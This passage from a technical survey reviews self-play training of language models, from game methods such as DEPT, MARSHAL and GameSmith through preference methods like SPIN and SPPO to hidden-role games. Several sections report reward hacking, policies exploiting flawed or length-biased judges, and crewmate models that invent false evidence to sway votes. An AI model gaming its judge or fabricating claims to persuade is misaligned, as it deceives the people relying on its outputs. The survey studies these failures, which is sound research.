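The team tested DEPT on three games. In Don't Say It, each player has a secret word and tries to get the other to say it. Negotiation is a trade in five resources with private values. In Two Dollar, the players split $2.00 under secret instructions, such as getting at least 80 cents. The trained models then played GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models. These are the average win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base, in percent:

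| Training method | Don't Say It | Negotiation | Two Dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.39 | 1.04 | 1.56 |
| SPIRAL | 45.88 | 16.84 | 27.65 |
| MARSHAL | 40.89 | 20.73 | 27.69 |
| GRPO, separate baseline per seat | 42.01 | 19.21 | 27.91 |
| DEPT | 56.73 | 32.35 | 34.07 |

The negotiation comparison gave the competing methods an advantage. Their play deteriorated so much during training that the team used their best checkpoints, but used the last checkpoint for DEPT.

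DEPT's gain in negotiation came mostly against weaker opponents. Against Gemini 2.0, DEPT won 43.67% of games and SPIRAL won 14.83%, but against GPT-5.1, DEPT won 17.84% and SPIRAL won 15.10%. The lead also shrank in a version of the game with random resource values and six turns instead of ten, where DEPT won 15.36% and GRPO won 14.52%. Much of DEPT's gain seems specific to the game it trained on.

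### Does a predictable result mean failure?

Good play can also produce uniform results. Two perfect tic-tac-toe players draw every game, so the match entropy is 0, both running averages are 0, and the intervention coefficient is 1. With extremes of 1 and −1, DEPT would then assign an advantage of 2 to a win, 0 to a loss and −1 to a draw, so it would train a perfect player to prefer losing to drawing.

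*Breaking the Impasse* acknowledges that a steady average reward "characterizes both successful convergence and failure", and adds match entropy to identify the failures. However, tic-tac-toe shows that match entropy can't distinguish failure from successful convergence either.

The negotiation game may have the same property. If the winner is the player whose holdings gained more value, a player who turns down every offer can't lose. Two such players are in equilibrium, and they draw every time. The falling win rate against Gemini doesn't rule this out, because a win rate treats a draw like a loss. A model that never traded would win 0% of its games and lose 0%. Separate figures for draws and losses would show whether the model had started playing safe or was playing badly.

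Li and colleagues observed more draws and better play in the same run. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model, then trained it by self-play on the three SPIRAL games. Draws rose from 7.1% of games in the first 20 steps to 25.0% in the last 20. Over the same training, the share of best-of-three series it won against another model on unseen game variants rose from 26.7% to 33.5%. Match entropy helps show whether self-play still produces a useful gradient, but a low value doesn't show that the model has more to learn.

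### MARSHAL: rewards for single turns

DEPT takes effect once the results have become uniform. MARSHAL, an earlier project, made the rewards more varied from the start. Yuan et al. trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game. In Mini Hanabi, both players get a point for each card played correctly, up to four points, so a good turn is rewarded immediately and games can end with a range of scores.

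MARSHAL gives each turn its own advantage. It adds up the rewards $r_j$ from turn $k$ to the end of the game, then subtracts the average of all such sums for the same seat $p$:

$$A_k=R_k-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{R}^p),\qquad R_k=\sum_{j\ge k}r_j$$

The original GRPO method for step-by-step rewards used the opposite order, normalising each reward before adding them up, so it subtracted the average once for every remaining turn. If the average reward per turn is 0.2 and a win is worth 1, the first move of a three-turn win gets $1-0.6=0.4$ and the first move of a six-turn win gets $1-1.2=-0.2$, before division by the standard deviation. Training then discourages the opening move of the longer game, even though that game was also a win.

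Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker give a game reward only at the end, so their reward sums differ between turns only because of small rewards for correct formatting and short answers. This limits how much the method can help in conversational games with a single final result, and may be why MARSHAL did little better than GRPO in DEPT's negotiation test.

Yuan et al. also separated the effect of the advantages from the effect of the games. In the scores below, 100 is optimal play and 0 is the worst performance they observed. Leduc poker and Simple Hanabi were not used in training.

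| Training | Mini Hanabi | Leduc poker | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARSHAL, all three games | 54.3 | 54.6 | 36.8 |
| SPIRAL's advantages, all three games | 24.9 | 6.1 | 5.5 |
| MARSHAL, tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker only | 24.5 | 30.0 | 11.5 |

Both parts helped on these games. Adding a cooperative game greatly improved play in Leduc poker, even though Leduc poker is purely competitive. But it didn't help in Kuhn poker, where the model trained on the two competitive games scored 47.6 and the model trained on all three scored 40.1.

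Adding the cooperative game also helped when copies of the model worked together on mathematics and general questions in AutoGen, a framework for teams of models. The average over seven benchmarks rose from 79.1 to 80.3 after training on the two competitive games, and to 82.2 after training on all three. In a debate framework, the average rose from 72.5 to 75.2 with the two competitive games and to 76.0 with all three. The largest single gain, ten points on the AIME mathematics test in AutoGen, amounts to three more correct answers out of 30.

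### GameSmith: a larger supply of games

A model can also run out of things to learn because it has only three games to play. Li and colleagues therefore built GameSmith, a system in which GPT-5 writes new zero-sum games. It writes the rules in ordinary language and then the code, working within one of three fixed templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards, or trading resources. The template deals the cards, hides private information and assigns the rewards. GPT-5 fills in the rest, such as which moves are legal or which hand is stronger. In one card game, for example, the hand with the higher median card wins.

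Code that runs may still implement the wrong game, so each candidate goes through replay checks. A program plays the same moves from the same random seed in two copies of the game and compares them. If it swaps one player's hidden cards, for example, the other player's view must stay the same until the showdown. In another check, simple bots play each other, and at least a quarter of their games must produce a winner. The team added this check after finding a trading game in which no trade benefited both players, so sensible players never traded and always drew.

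Then a second model, Qwen3-32B, writes its own code from the same rules without seeing the first version. If the two versions ever give different results, the game is rejected. To test the checks, the team planted 30 faults in the original SPIRAL games, and the checks caught all of them. Only the comparison with independent code caught the three faults that made the loser the winner. But the comparison can't catch a mistake that both models make. When the team checked ten accepted games by hand against their written rules, eight matched exactly and two deviated slightly.

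GPT-5 proposed 80 games, and the system accepted 26. Together with the three originals and their variations in rules, size and notation, these made 336 variants. *Survive or Collapse* (2026) supports being this strict in a related setting, where a model writes programming tasks for itself to solve. Strictly filtering the tasks kept training stable with every reward tested, and none of the rewards was enough to keep it stable without the filter.

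### A baseline for hundreds of variants

SPIRAL keeps a running average for each game and seat. With hundreds of variants, each average gets only an occasional update and lags behind the model. GameSmith's baseline, called CRAB, shares information between variants:

$$b=\frac{K\bar y+\kappa m}{K+\kappa}$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average reward in the $K$ other games of the same variant and seat in the current batch. The second estimate, $m$, is the reward predicted by a linear model from the variant's rules, size and seat, using earlier batches. The constant $\kappa$ sets the weight of that prediction. In the main runs $K$ and $\kappa$ are both 4, so the two estimates count equally. If the other four games were three wins and a loss, $\bar y$ is 0.5. If $m$ is 0.1, the baseline is 0.3 and a win gets an advantage of 0.7. The system also subtracts half of a rough estimate of how good the current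 position is, so that a move from a winning position gets less credit.

This baseline doesn't depend on the moves it is used to evaluate, so unlike DEPT's baseline, it leaves the average update unchanged. Its advantages are rarely zero, even when all five games of a variant end the same way. But Li and colleagues point out that a nonzero advantage isn't necessarily useful. If every available move leads to the same result, the advantages are just noise that averages out. Variety in the results still has to come from the games, and the larger collection helped with that. With CRAB, draws on the new games fell from 7.4% to 5.3% for Qwen3-4B-Base, though they rose to between 11% and 14% for three other models.

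### How much self-play contributed

GameSmith trains a model in two stages. The model first imitates games that Qwen3-32B played against itself, a step known as distillation, and then it plays against itself. These are the average scores on 13 reasoning benchmarks:

| Starting model | Before | After distillation | After self-play | Self-play's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 62.5 | 64.9 | 12% |
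| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 70.3 | 73.1 | 14% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 | 43.1 | 47.9 | 48.8 | 16% |
| GLM-4-9B-0414 | 54.3 | 65.1 | 65.4 | 3% |

So self-play accounted for only 2.4 of the 19.4 points that Qwen3-4B-Base gained. As in the team's runs on the SPIRAL games, distillation came first and left less room for self-play to improve the model. But the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints, while the distillation scores come from the end of training, so the comparison may favor self-play.

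For most of the run, whether self-play helped at all depended on the choice of baseline. With SPIRAL's running averages as the baseline on the new games, Qwen3-4B-Base fell below its starting score by step 40 and recovered only near the end. Its best checkpoint scored 62.7, barely above the distilled model.

Self-play didn't improve game performance much either. On unseen variants, the distilled Qwen3-4B-Base won 39.7% of its best-of-three series against Qwen3-4B-Instruct before self-play and 42.5% after. With 702 series in each test, this difference could easily be due to chance. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, training the same base model on the records of search programs raised its win rate on unseen board games from 15% to 45%, without any self-play by the language model.

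### What the win rates leave untested

All these tests of playing strength used opponents that did not adapt to the trained model. A model may win more often against GPT-5.1 or Gemini by exploiting their particular weaknesses. Its win rate against them doesn't measure how much it could lose to an opponent designed to exploit it.

Even a perfect opponent isn't enough if it doesn't adapt. Yuan et al. tested their poker players against an exact equilibrium policy in Kuhn poker and a close approximation in Leduc poker. An equilibrium policy doesn't adapt to exploit an opponent's bad habits. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, it only breaks even against someone who always plays rock.

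Some weaknesses are visible without such a test. *Breaking the Impasse* presents a negotiation transcript as an example of the effective reasoning that DEPT produces. In it, the opponent offers three units of wood for two of ore. The model correctly calculates that the wood is worth 36 points to it and the ore 80, but accepts anyway and loses 44 points. An opponent trained against this model would have an incentive to repeat the offer.

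## What do preference-training methods mean by self-play?

In preference training, self-play means that a model's answers to ordinary prompts compete, either with reference answers from another source or with each other, depending on the method. When they compete with each other, a judge, usually a second language model, evaluates them. The model does not play a separate game such as poker or tic-tac-toe.

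### SPIN: telling reference answers from the model's own

*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduced SPIN, which starts with a model already trained on a set of prompts with good human answers. In each round, the previous version of the model acts as the opponent and answers the prompts. The new version learns to distinguish the human answers from the opponent's, then becomes the opponent in the next round.

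The new version scores an answer by how much more probable it makes that answer than the old version did. Training pushes the human answer's score above the score of the model's own answer:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right],\qquad \ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the human answer and $y'$ the opponent's answer. The old weights are $\theta_t$, the new ones are $\theta$, and a larger $\lambda$ means smaller changes per round. The old and new weights are identical at the start of a round, so the loss is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. If $\lambda$ is 1 and training doubles the probability of the human answer and halves that of the opponent's answer, the loss falls to 0.22.

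The score comes from the model's own probabilities, so training the model to recognise human answers also makes it more likely to write them. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common way to train on pairs of better and worse answers, uses the same formula. SPIN always labels the human answer as the better one.

Learning stops when the model produces each answer as often as the human data does. Chen and colleagues proved that the old weights then already minimise the loss. They also worked out where an ideal round would lead:

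$$p_{\theta_{t+1}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$ the right side is $p_{\text{data}}$, so one perfect round would reproduce the reference answers. SPIN is therefore an indirect form of imitation, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the human data caps its performance. In their experiments, the answers treated as human came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues written by OpenAI's models.

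The experiments started from a 7-billion-parameter model that had already trained on this data. The model's average on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, with gains of 2.66 points in the first round, 1.32 in the second and less after that. More passes of ordinary fine-tuning on the same data added less than a point.

### When the gap closes

SPIN's gains don't always last. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SPACE*, trained Mistral-7B for five rounds with SPIN and with their own method, SPACE. These are the average scores on ten benchmarks, in percent:

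| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

Mistral-7B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 37.68 to 34.70 after training with SPIN, but reached 46.02 with SPACE. The comparison may understate SPIN's performance, because Chen and colleagues designed it for a model that had already trained on the reference answers, and Mistral-7B had not.

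The SPACE paper identifies a problem with SPIN's loss, which depends only on the gap between two scores. If the opponent's answer is identical to the human one, the scores cancel and the loss is the same for any weights. But this is an extreme case. A model can match the human data overall and still write a different answer to a given prompt, and SPIN's loss would then still favor leaving the model unchanged. Noise is a more likely problem. Once the human answers are no better than the model's own, the labels carry no information, yet training on a limited set of pairs still raises one answer's score and lowers the other's.

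The team also measured a second weakness in SPIN. The scores of the human answers fell during training, and the gap grew only because the scores of the model's own answers fell faster. So the model was becoming less likely to write the good human answers.

SPACE scores the two types of answer separately. Let $r(y)$ be the log of the new version's probability for an answer divided by the old version's. With equal numbers of human and generated answers, the loss is

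$$L=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(r(y))+\log\sigma(-r(y'))\big],\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

If $y$ and $y'$ are identical, this loss is lowest at $r=0$, so the model does not change. The scores of human answers also rose during training.

*Triplets Better Than Pairs* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps SPIN's comparison between the reference answers and the model's recent answers, and adds a second. It also trains the model to prefer its recent answers to those it generated before training began, which leaves something to learn once the recent answers match the reference answers. This assumes that the recent answers are better than the earlier ones, so if a round of training makes the model worse, the second comparison reinforces the damage. Neither repair removes SPIN's ceiling, since both still treat the reference answers as the best possible ones.

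### Answers as moves in a game

A method needs no reference answers if a judge can compare the model's answers with each other. The usual approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a reward model to give each answer a single score. The difference between two scores predicts which answer people will prefer. Single scores always put the answers in a ranking, even when people's preferences don't form a consistent ranking.

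Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the score with a preference model. It reads two answers and estimates $\mathcal{P}(y\succ y'\mid x)$, the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to $y'$. This defines a game in which two policies each submit one answer to the same prompt, and each policy's payoff is the probability that the person prefers its answer. The goal is the policy with the best guaranteed result:

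$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')$$

The two payoffs always add up to 1, so subtracting a half from each makes the game zero-sum. The game is symmetric, so its value under the original payoffs is one half. An equilibrium policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, on average.

Munos and colleagues give an example in which three people rank three answers to the same prompt:

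| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | A | B | C |

Each person's ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. The best a reward model can do is give A, B and C the same score and predict a tie for every pair.

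The game is like rock-paper-scissors, except that the stronger answer in each pair wins only two thirds of the time. A policy that always answers A loses two thirds of its comparisons to one that always answers C. In the only equilibrium, each policy gives each answer a third of the time. Against that mixture, A wins half of its comparisons with itself, two thirds with B and a third with C, for an average of one half. B and C also average one half.

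A policy that maximises a single score can also change abruptly when the population changes slightly. Suppose the three people stand for groups that make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population. B then has the highest average win rate, so a reward model trained on evenly sampled pairs ranks it first, and the policy always answers B. If the second group makes up 30% instead, and the other two 35% each, the policy switches entirely to A. The equilibrium changes much less, from 40% A, 30% B and 30% C to 30% A, 30% B and 40% C.

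### How training approaches the equilibrium

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, start from a classical rule for solving such games. Each round multiplies the probability of an answer by a factor that grows with its win rate against the current policy:

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_t(y\mid x)\,\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)\big)$$

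Here $\eta$ is the step size. In the cyclic example, suppose the policy answers A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each. C wins about 54% of its comparisons with this policy, A wins 50% and B 46%. The update therefore makes C more common. As in rock-paper-scissors, the policy can keep circling the even mixture, but the average of all the policies so far approaches that mixture.

Wu and colleagues prove their guarantee for this average. After $T$ rounds, the bound on its distance from equilibrium is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving the bound takes four times as many rounds. Using the average would mean storing every version of the model and picking one at random for each answer. The proof also assumes that the model can represent each ideal update and that training finds it exactly.

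Their practical algorithm, SPPO, samples several answers to each prompt and has a small judge, PairRM, compare them. It then fits the change in each answer's probability to the answer's estimated win rate:

$$\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}-\eta\left(\hat P(y\succ\pi_t\mid x)-\tfrac12\right)\right)^2$$

With $\eta=1$, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons should become about 35% more probable, and one that wins half should stay the same. As in SPACE, each answer has its own target, so the model can't minimize the loss just by making bad answers less likely. On AlpacaEval 2.0, SPPO raised Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by over 11 points, to 28.53%. A language model judges the answers in this benchmark, and a statistical correction reduces the judge's bias towards long ones.

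Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, has a guarantee for the last policy instead of the average. It adds a penalty, of strength $\tau$, for drifting from a reference model $\mu$, much like the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. The opponent is a blend of the current policy and the reference:

$$\pi_t^\mu(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\tau}\mu(y)^{\eta\tau},\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t^\mu(y)\exp\big(\eta\,\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t^\mu)\big)$$

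With suitable step sizes, the KL distance between the last policy and the equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. But this equilibrium is for the game with the penalty included, so it is biased towards the reference. If the reference nearly always answers A in the cyclic example, the result won't be the even mixture. Halving the penalty reduces this bias but makes the bound four times as large. The proof also assumes that the policy is a table with a separate probability for every possible answer, whereas changing a language model's weights affects many answers at once.

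Munos and colleagues tried the approach on text summarisation, with a large language model as the judge. Their best blend beat pure self-play 59% of the time. Pure self-play beat a policy trained only against the fixed starting model in 79% of comparisons, but was about even with ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. They did little tuning and present the experiment as an illustration.

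Later algorithms have stronger guarantees for the last policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) and *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (Zhou and Fazel, 2025) prove that this policy converges to the equilibrium of the original game, without the bias towards a reference policy. However, most analyses in this field assume fixed, known payoffs, as *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) points out. In practice, a trainer has to pay for each comparison.

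### Which of the old problems can arise?

Defection doesn't arise in the preference game because the players have no joint benefit. The players also can't choose incompatible equilibrium strategies, since the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are interchangeable.

Training can cycle whenever the judge's preferences contain a cycle, even though every exact update produces a policy that does at least as well as the previous one in a direct comparison. Regularisation and averaging can remedy this in theory, but practical training often departs from the theory.

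*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026) shows how far an implementation can differ from the theory behind it. The paper rebuilds *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024), another method for approaching the equilibrium, which in theory uses win rates and returns the average of all its policies. In the rebuilt version, GPT-4o rates five answers from the model and one that GPT-4o wrote itself, DPO trains the model on pairs with clearly different ratings, and the result is a single checkpoint after three rounds. The paper does not test the average policy or cyclic preferences.

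Tsai and colleagues found possible evidence of forgetting. Their method normally reuses some training pairs from earlier rounds, and without them the model's win rate against GPT-4o was 35.0% instead of 44.9%. They suggest that the model may return to behavior that earlier rounds had penalized, but they compared only overall scores, from one run of each version.

The more serious problem is that a policy can exploit a flawed judge, and reaching the equilibrium doesn't prevent this. If a judge always prefers the longer answer, the equilibrium policy writes the longest answer it can. No other policy can beat it, although people may find its answers useless. *RSPO* (2025) warns of this problem in SPPO, whose judge, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters and may judge badly once the model's answers no longer resemble those PairRM trained on. It proposes keeping the policy close to a reference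 model. The judge's win rates also may not reflect how much two answers differ, so *S-SPPO* (2026) adjusts them according to how similar the answers are in meaning.

Tsai and colleagues saw possible signs of exploitation. Over three rounds, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, while its average answer grew from 2,237 to 3,786 characters. Mistral 7B's win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, and its answers became more than five times as long. Longer answers can be more informative, and the win rates are corrected for length. Still, part of the gain may come from imitating the kind of answer GPT-4o rates highly, because GPT-4o rated the training answers, supplied the model answers and judged the final test. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the training answers instead, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate rose by 8.4 percentage points rather than 13.6.

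AlpacaEval 2.0 can be exploited despite its correction for length. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a program gave the same specially crafted reply to every prompt and achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

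## What do models learn from games with hidden roles?

In a hidden-role game, a small informed team hides inside a larger group that has to find it by talking. The game is zero-sum between the two sides, but players on the same side still have to coordinate, and most of them don't know who their teammates are. The guarantees for two-player zero-sum games therefore don't apply. Most of the research uses three games:

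- Werewolf, often with two werewolves, a Seer, a Doctor and three villagers. Each night the werewolves choose a victim, the Seer learns whether one player is a werewolf, and the Doctor protects one player. By day everyone talks and votes to eliminate a suspect. The werewolves win once they are as numerous as the others.
- Avalon, in which players propose and approve teams for missions that hidden evil players want to fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the evil side loses the missions, its Assassin can still win by naming Merlin.
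- Among Us, in which crewmates carry out tasks around a map while an imposter kills them. Finding a body starts a discussion and a vote.

A win or loss is very weak evidence of which sentence helped. A villager can identify the werewolf, argue well and still lose because the others vote badly. If a sentence raised a team's chance of winning from 50% to 52%, it would take about 5,000 games with the sentence and 5,000 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

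In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every part in a conversation and divided the final reward in two steps, first among the turns and then among the words in each turn. This makes the updates less noisy, but all the information still comes from the final result. Every game of Werewolf has a winner, even when both sides play badly, so training can reward nonsense. The team ran into reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards without doing what its designers wanted, and proposed filtering turns by quality.

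### Choosing among candidate actions

Researchers had trained Werewolf agents with reinforcement learning by 2018, but early agents usually used predefined messages instead of natural language. A project released in 2023 combined such training with a language model but left the language model unchanged. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, wanted to correct a bias they had seen in GPT-4. In 100 games of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-4 always concluded that it should choose at random, but it chose rock too often. In Werewolf, a prompted model tended to kill Player 0 on the first night, so a Doctor who always protected Player 0 could exploit it.

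One agent for hidden-role games prompts a language model to deduce the players' roles and propose several different actions or statements. A small network then picks one. This network learned by playing against its own earlier versions and against prompted agents with fixed styles of play.

After training, the werewolves spread their choice of first victim almost evenly across players. The Doctor protected itself on the first night 94% of the time, up from 62%, which avoids wasting the protection on a werewolf. When two players claimed to be the Seer, the trained villager abstained much less often than the prompted villager, which abstained 69% of the time even though one of the two had to be lying.

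Replacing the trained network with the language model's own choice lowered the agent's win rate from 30% to 23% as villagers and from 70% to 61% as werewolves. In games with six human players, the agent won 52% of the time, the same as a human in that seat, while a prompted agent won 42%.

The network can only pick from what the language model proposes. *Learning to Discuss Strategically* (2024) gave the trained policy more control over speech in One Night Ultimate Werewolf, a shorter version of the game. The policy picks a discussion tactic, and the language model writes a statement that follows it.

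### Training the speaker

Later projects fine-tuned the language model. In *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025) grouped similar speeches into clusters and solved a simplified game in which each cluster counts as one move. They then trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer speeches from the better clusters. Over three rounds of this process, the model's win rate against its final version rose from 54% to 73% as werewolves and from 18% to 27% as villagers.

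The speeches changed too. In the first round, some werewolves gave away their own role. Later they posed as the Seer with made-up results, or defended each other by casting suspicion on somebody else. The real Seer learned to ask all the villagers to vote for the same suspect.

*CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) repeated this method with a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Training raised the model's win rate from 44% to 48% against a prompted GPT-4o, and from 50% to 58% against its own untrained version. Each comparison used 100 games, so either gain could be due to chance.

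In *Multi-agent KTO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) first trained models to imitate 331 games annotated by expert players. The models then played in mixed groups with other models, and the team labelled individual actions as good or bad without waiting for the result of the game. Some labels came from hand-written rules. For example, a Witch poisoning a werewolf was labelled good. Other labels came from the votes, since a player the others vote out has probably spoken badly, or from a strong language model that checked speeches against the facts of the game.

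They compared several ways of training a 14-billion-parameter model. The "hybrid agent" below uses a separate trained policy for decisions and a language model for speech. These are win rates in percent:

| Training | Against GPT-4o | Against the hybrid agent | Against the imitation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 56 | 42 | 50 |
| Varied opponents, each action labelled | 63 | 45 | 52 |
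| Varied opponents, labels from wins and losses | 55 | 37 | 47 |
| Self-play, each action labelled | 44 | 29 | 62 |

Training on labels based on wins and losses left the model no better than imitation did, and possibly slightly worse. With self-play, the model learned to beat the version it had trained against but got worse against all other opponents. In SPIRAL, self-play worked better than training against one fixed opponent, but here a varied pool of opponents worked better than self-play. Xu, Yu and colleagues found a difference in the same direction, but it was only four points on each side, about the size of their reported uncertainty.

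The 72-billion-parameter version won 12 of 20 games against experienced human players, which is too few games to distinguish from an even match.

### Among Us: rewarding listening and speaking

Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained models using the simulator's record of who the imposter is. They therefore didn't need hand-written rules or expert games, which take a lot of work to produce.

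The game is a version of Among Us with four crewmates and one imposter on a small grid of rooms. Players see only what happens in their own room, and crewmates see nothing while they work on a task. In a discussion, each living player speaks twice, using at most 20 tokens each time. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or voting out the imposter. Every player is a copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version of RWKV, an open language model.

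Before the discussion and after every message, the simulator asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probabilities. The answers don't affect the game, but they provide two training signals. The first is the listening loss:

$$L_L=-\log\pi(q\mid\tau_t^i)$$

Here $q$ is a vote for the true imposter and $\tau_t^i$ is everything crewmate $i$ has seen and heard so far. A crewmate that gives the true imposter a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39, and one that gives 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. This is supervised learning with a known answer, and it teaches the model what observations and other players' messages imply about who the imposter is.

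There is no correct answer for what to say, so the speaking reward measures a message's effect on the crew:

$$B_t=\sum_{k\in C_t}\pi^k(q\mid\tau_t^k),\qquad r_t^s=B_t-B_{t'}$$

Here $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. Suppose three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true imposter. After one of them speaks, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4. The total rises from 1.0 to 1.5, so the speaker earns 0.5. If the total had fallen, the reward would have been negative. The speaker gets credit for its own message even if the crew later loses.

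The imposter's speaking reward has the opposite sign from the crewmates', so the imposter is rewarded for drawing suspicion away from itself. Crewmates and imposters train in turn, each against an earlier version of the other side.

### How well the crewmates played

Models trained with the full method won twice as often as those trained with plain reinforcement learning, which rewarded only winning and finishing tasks. They also won more than three times as often as a model over four times their size that had no such training. Most of the improvement came from training the models to listen, and the speaking reward added relatively little. Models trained to listen tended to share their suspicions even without a reward for doing so.

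When Sarkar and colleagues applied plain reinforcement learning to a model that could already identify imposters, the model soon lost that ability and went back to voting for every player with equal probability.

The imposter in these comparisons was a frozen model that had never been trained to deceive, so the team also plotted exploitability curves. For each round of training, one curve shows how often that round's crewmates beat an imposter trained specifically against them. The other shows how often crewmates trained specifically against that round's imposter beat it. If the curves are far apart, at least one side still has a lot to gain by adapting. The curves converged after a few rounds, with the crewmates winning between 51% and 56% of games, depending on the random seed.

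So the crewmates' strategy didn't collapse when the imposter adapted. A win rate close to one half has no special meaning here, because the two sides differ in size and powers. The rate could also be lower against a better-trained imposter, which might find weaknesses that these imposters missed.

The trained imposters copied the way crewmates talked and accused someone else when accused. This sometimes worked, because crewmates who hadn't seen the killing tended to support whatever others claimed.

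### Silence, gibberish and invented evidence

In earlier versions, all the crewmates learned at the same time, and sometimes their strategy was to stop talking. Each crewmate produced only a line break on its turn, so the imposter was the only player who spoke, and the others voted it out. In a similar strategy, the crewmates all waited in the starting room, where they could see any killing or vote out whoever left.

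These strategies won nearly every game in the first round of training. But an imposter that knew the rule could stay silent too, and a crewmate that didn't know it would get voted out. Silence was a convention that helped only if every teammate followed it, and the reward was the same whether crewmates won this way or through real detective work.

The remedy was to freeze one crewmate after it had learned to listen. It received no further training, so it kept talking whatever the others did. If one of the learning crewmates has died and the other two stay silent, only the frozen crewmate and the imposter speak. A speaker is then as likely to be innocent as guilty, so the two silent crewmates have to judge what the speakers say.

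This makes the convention unreliable but still possible, because if the imposter kills the frozen crewmate first, the imposter is again the only one talking. Still, Sarkar and colleagues report that freezing one crewmate solved the problem in practice.

When the penalty for drifting from the original model was too weak, every model trained with reinforcement learning stopped using English within a few rounds. The models wrote random tokens in discussions instead and stopped improving. Separately, the models wrote game-action tokens in the middle of conversations, because training had made those tokens more likely everywhere. The team fixed this by also training the models to predict what they would observe next, which preserved their ability to model language.

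The third failure remained in the final models. Crewmates often made up evidence and said whatever would convince the others. In one sample game, someone finds Purple's body in one room. Green then reports a body in a different room and accuses Red of killing Blue. Blue is alive and speaks next, but Red really is the imposter, and the crew votes Red out.

The speaking reward encourages false reports, because it measures only whether the crew's suspicion moves towards the right player. A false sighting gets the same reward as a true one if it has the same effect. Training the models to predict observations may have made the problem worse, since it also led them to phrase their messages like observations. Sarkar and colleagues leave open whether the false reports come from the poor memory of small models or would persist in larger ones.

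Other rewards for persuasion have the same gap. *The Stackelberg Speaker* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to rewrite another agent's statements. The reward increases as a statement makes the next player more likely to give replies the speaker wants and less likely to give replies it doesn't want, but it has no term for whether the statement is true. Rewriting raised a prompted agent's win rate from 35.0% to 39.7% in Werewolf and from 48.7% to 56.4% in Avalon.

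*CaM-Wolf* tries to make a model base its conclusions on evidence. The model earns 1 point for correctly guessing a role. The system then deletes each cited piece of evidence from the game record and asks the model to guess again. If the guess stays the same, the model loses points because that evidence apparently didn't matter. The resulting agent won 70% of its games against a prompted Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct.

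This reward can also penalise good reasoning. Suppose two players saw the same killing and the model cites both of their reports. Deleting either report leaves the other, so the model's guess doesn't change. The model loses half a point for each report, which cancels the point it earned for guessing correctly. The check covers only the reasoning behind a guess, so a model could reason from real evidence and still invent something more persuasive to say aloud.

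### The same lesson in more games

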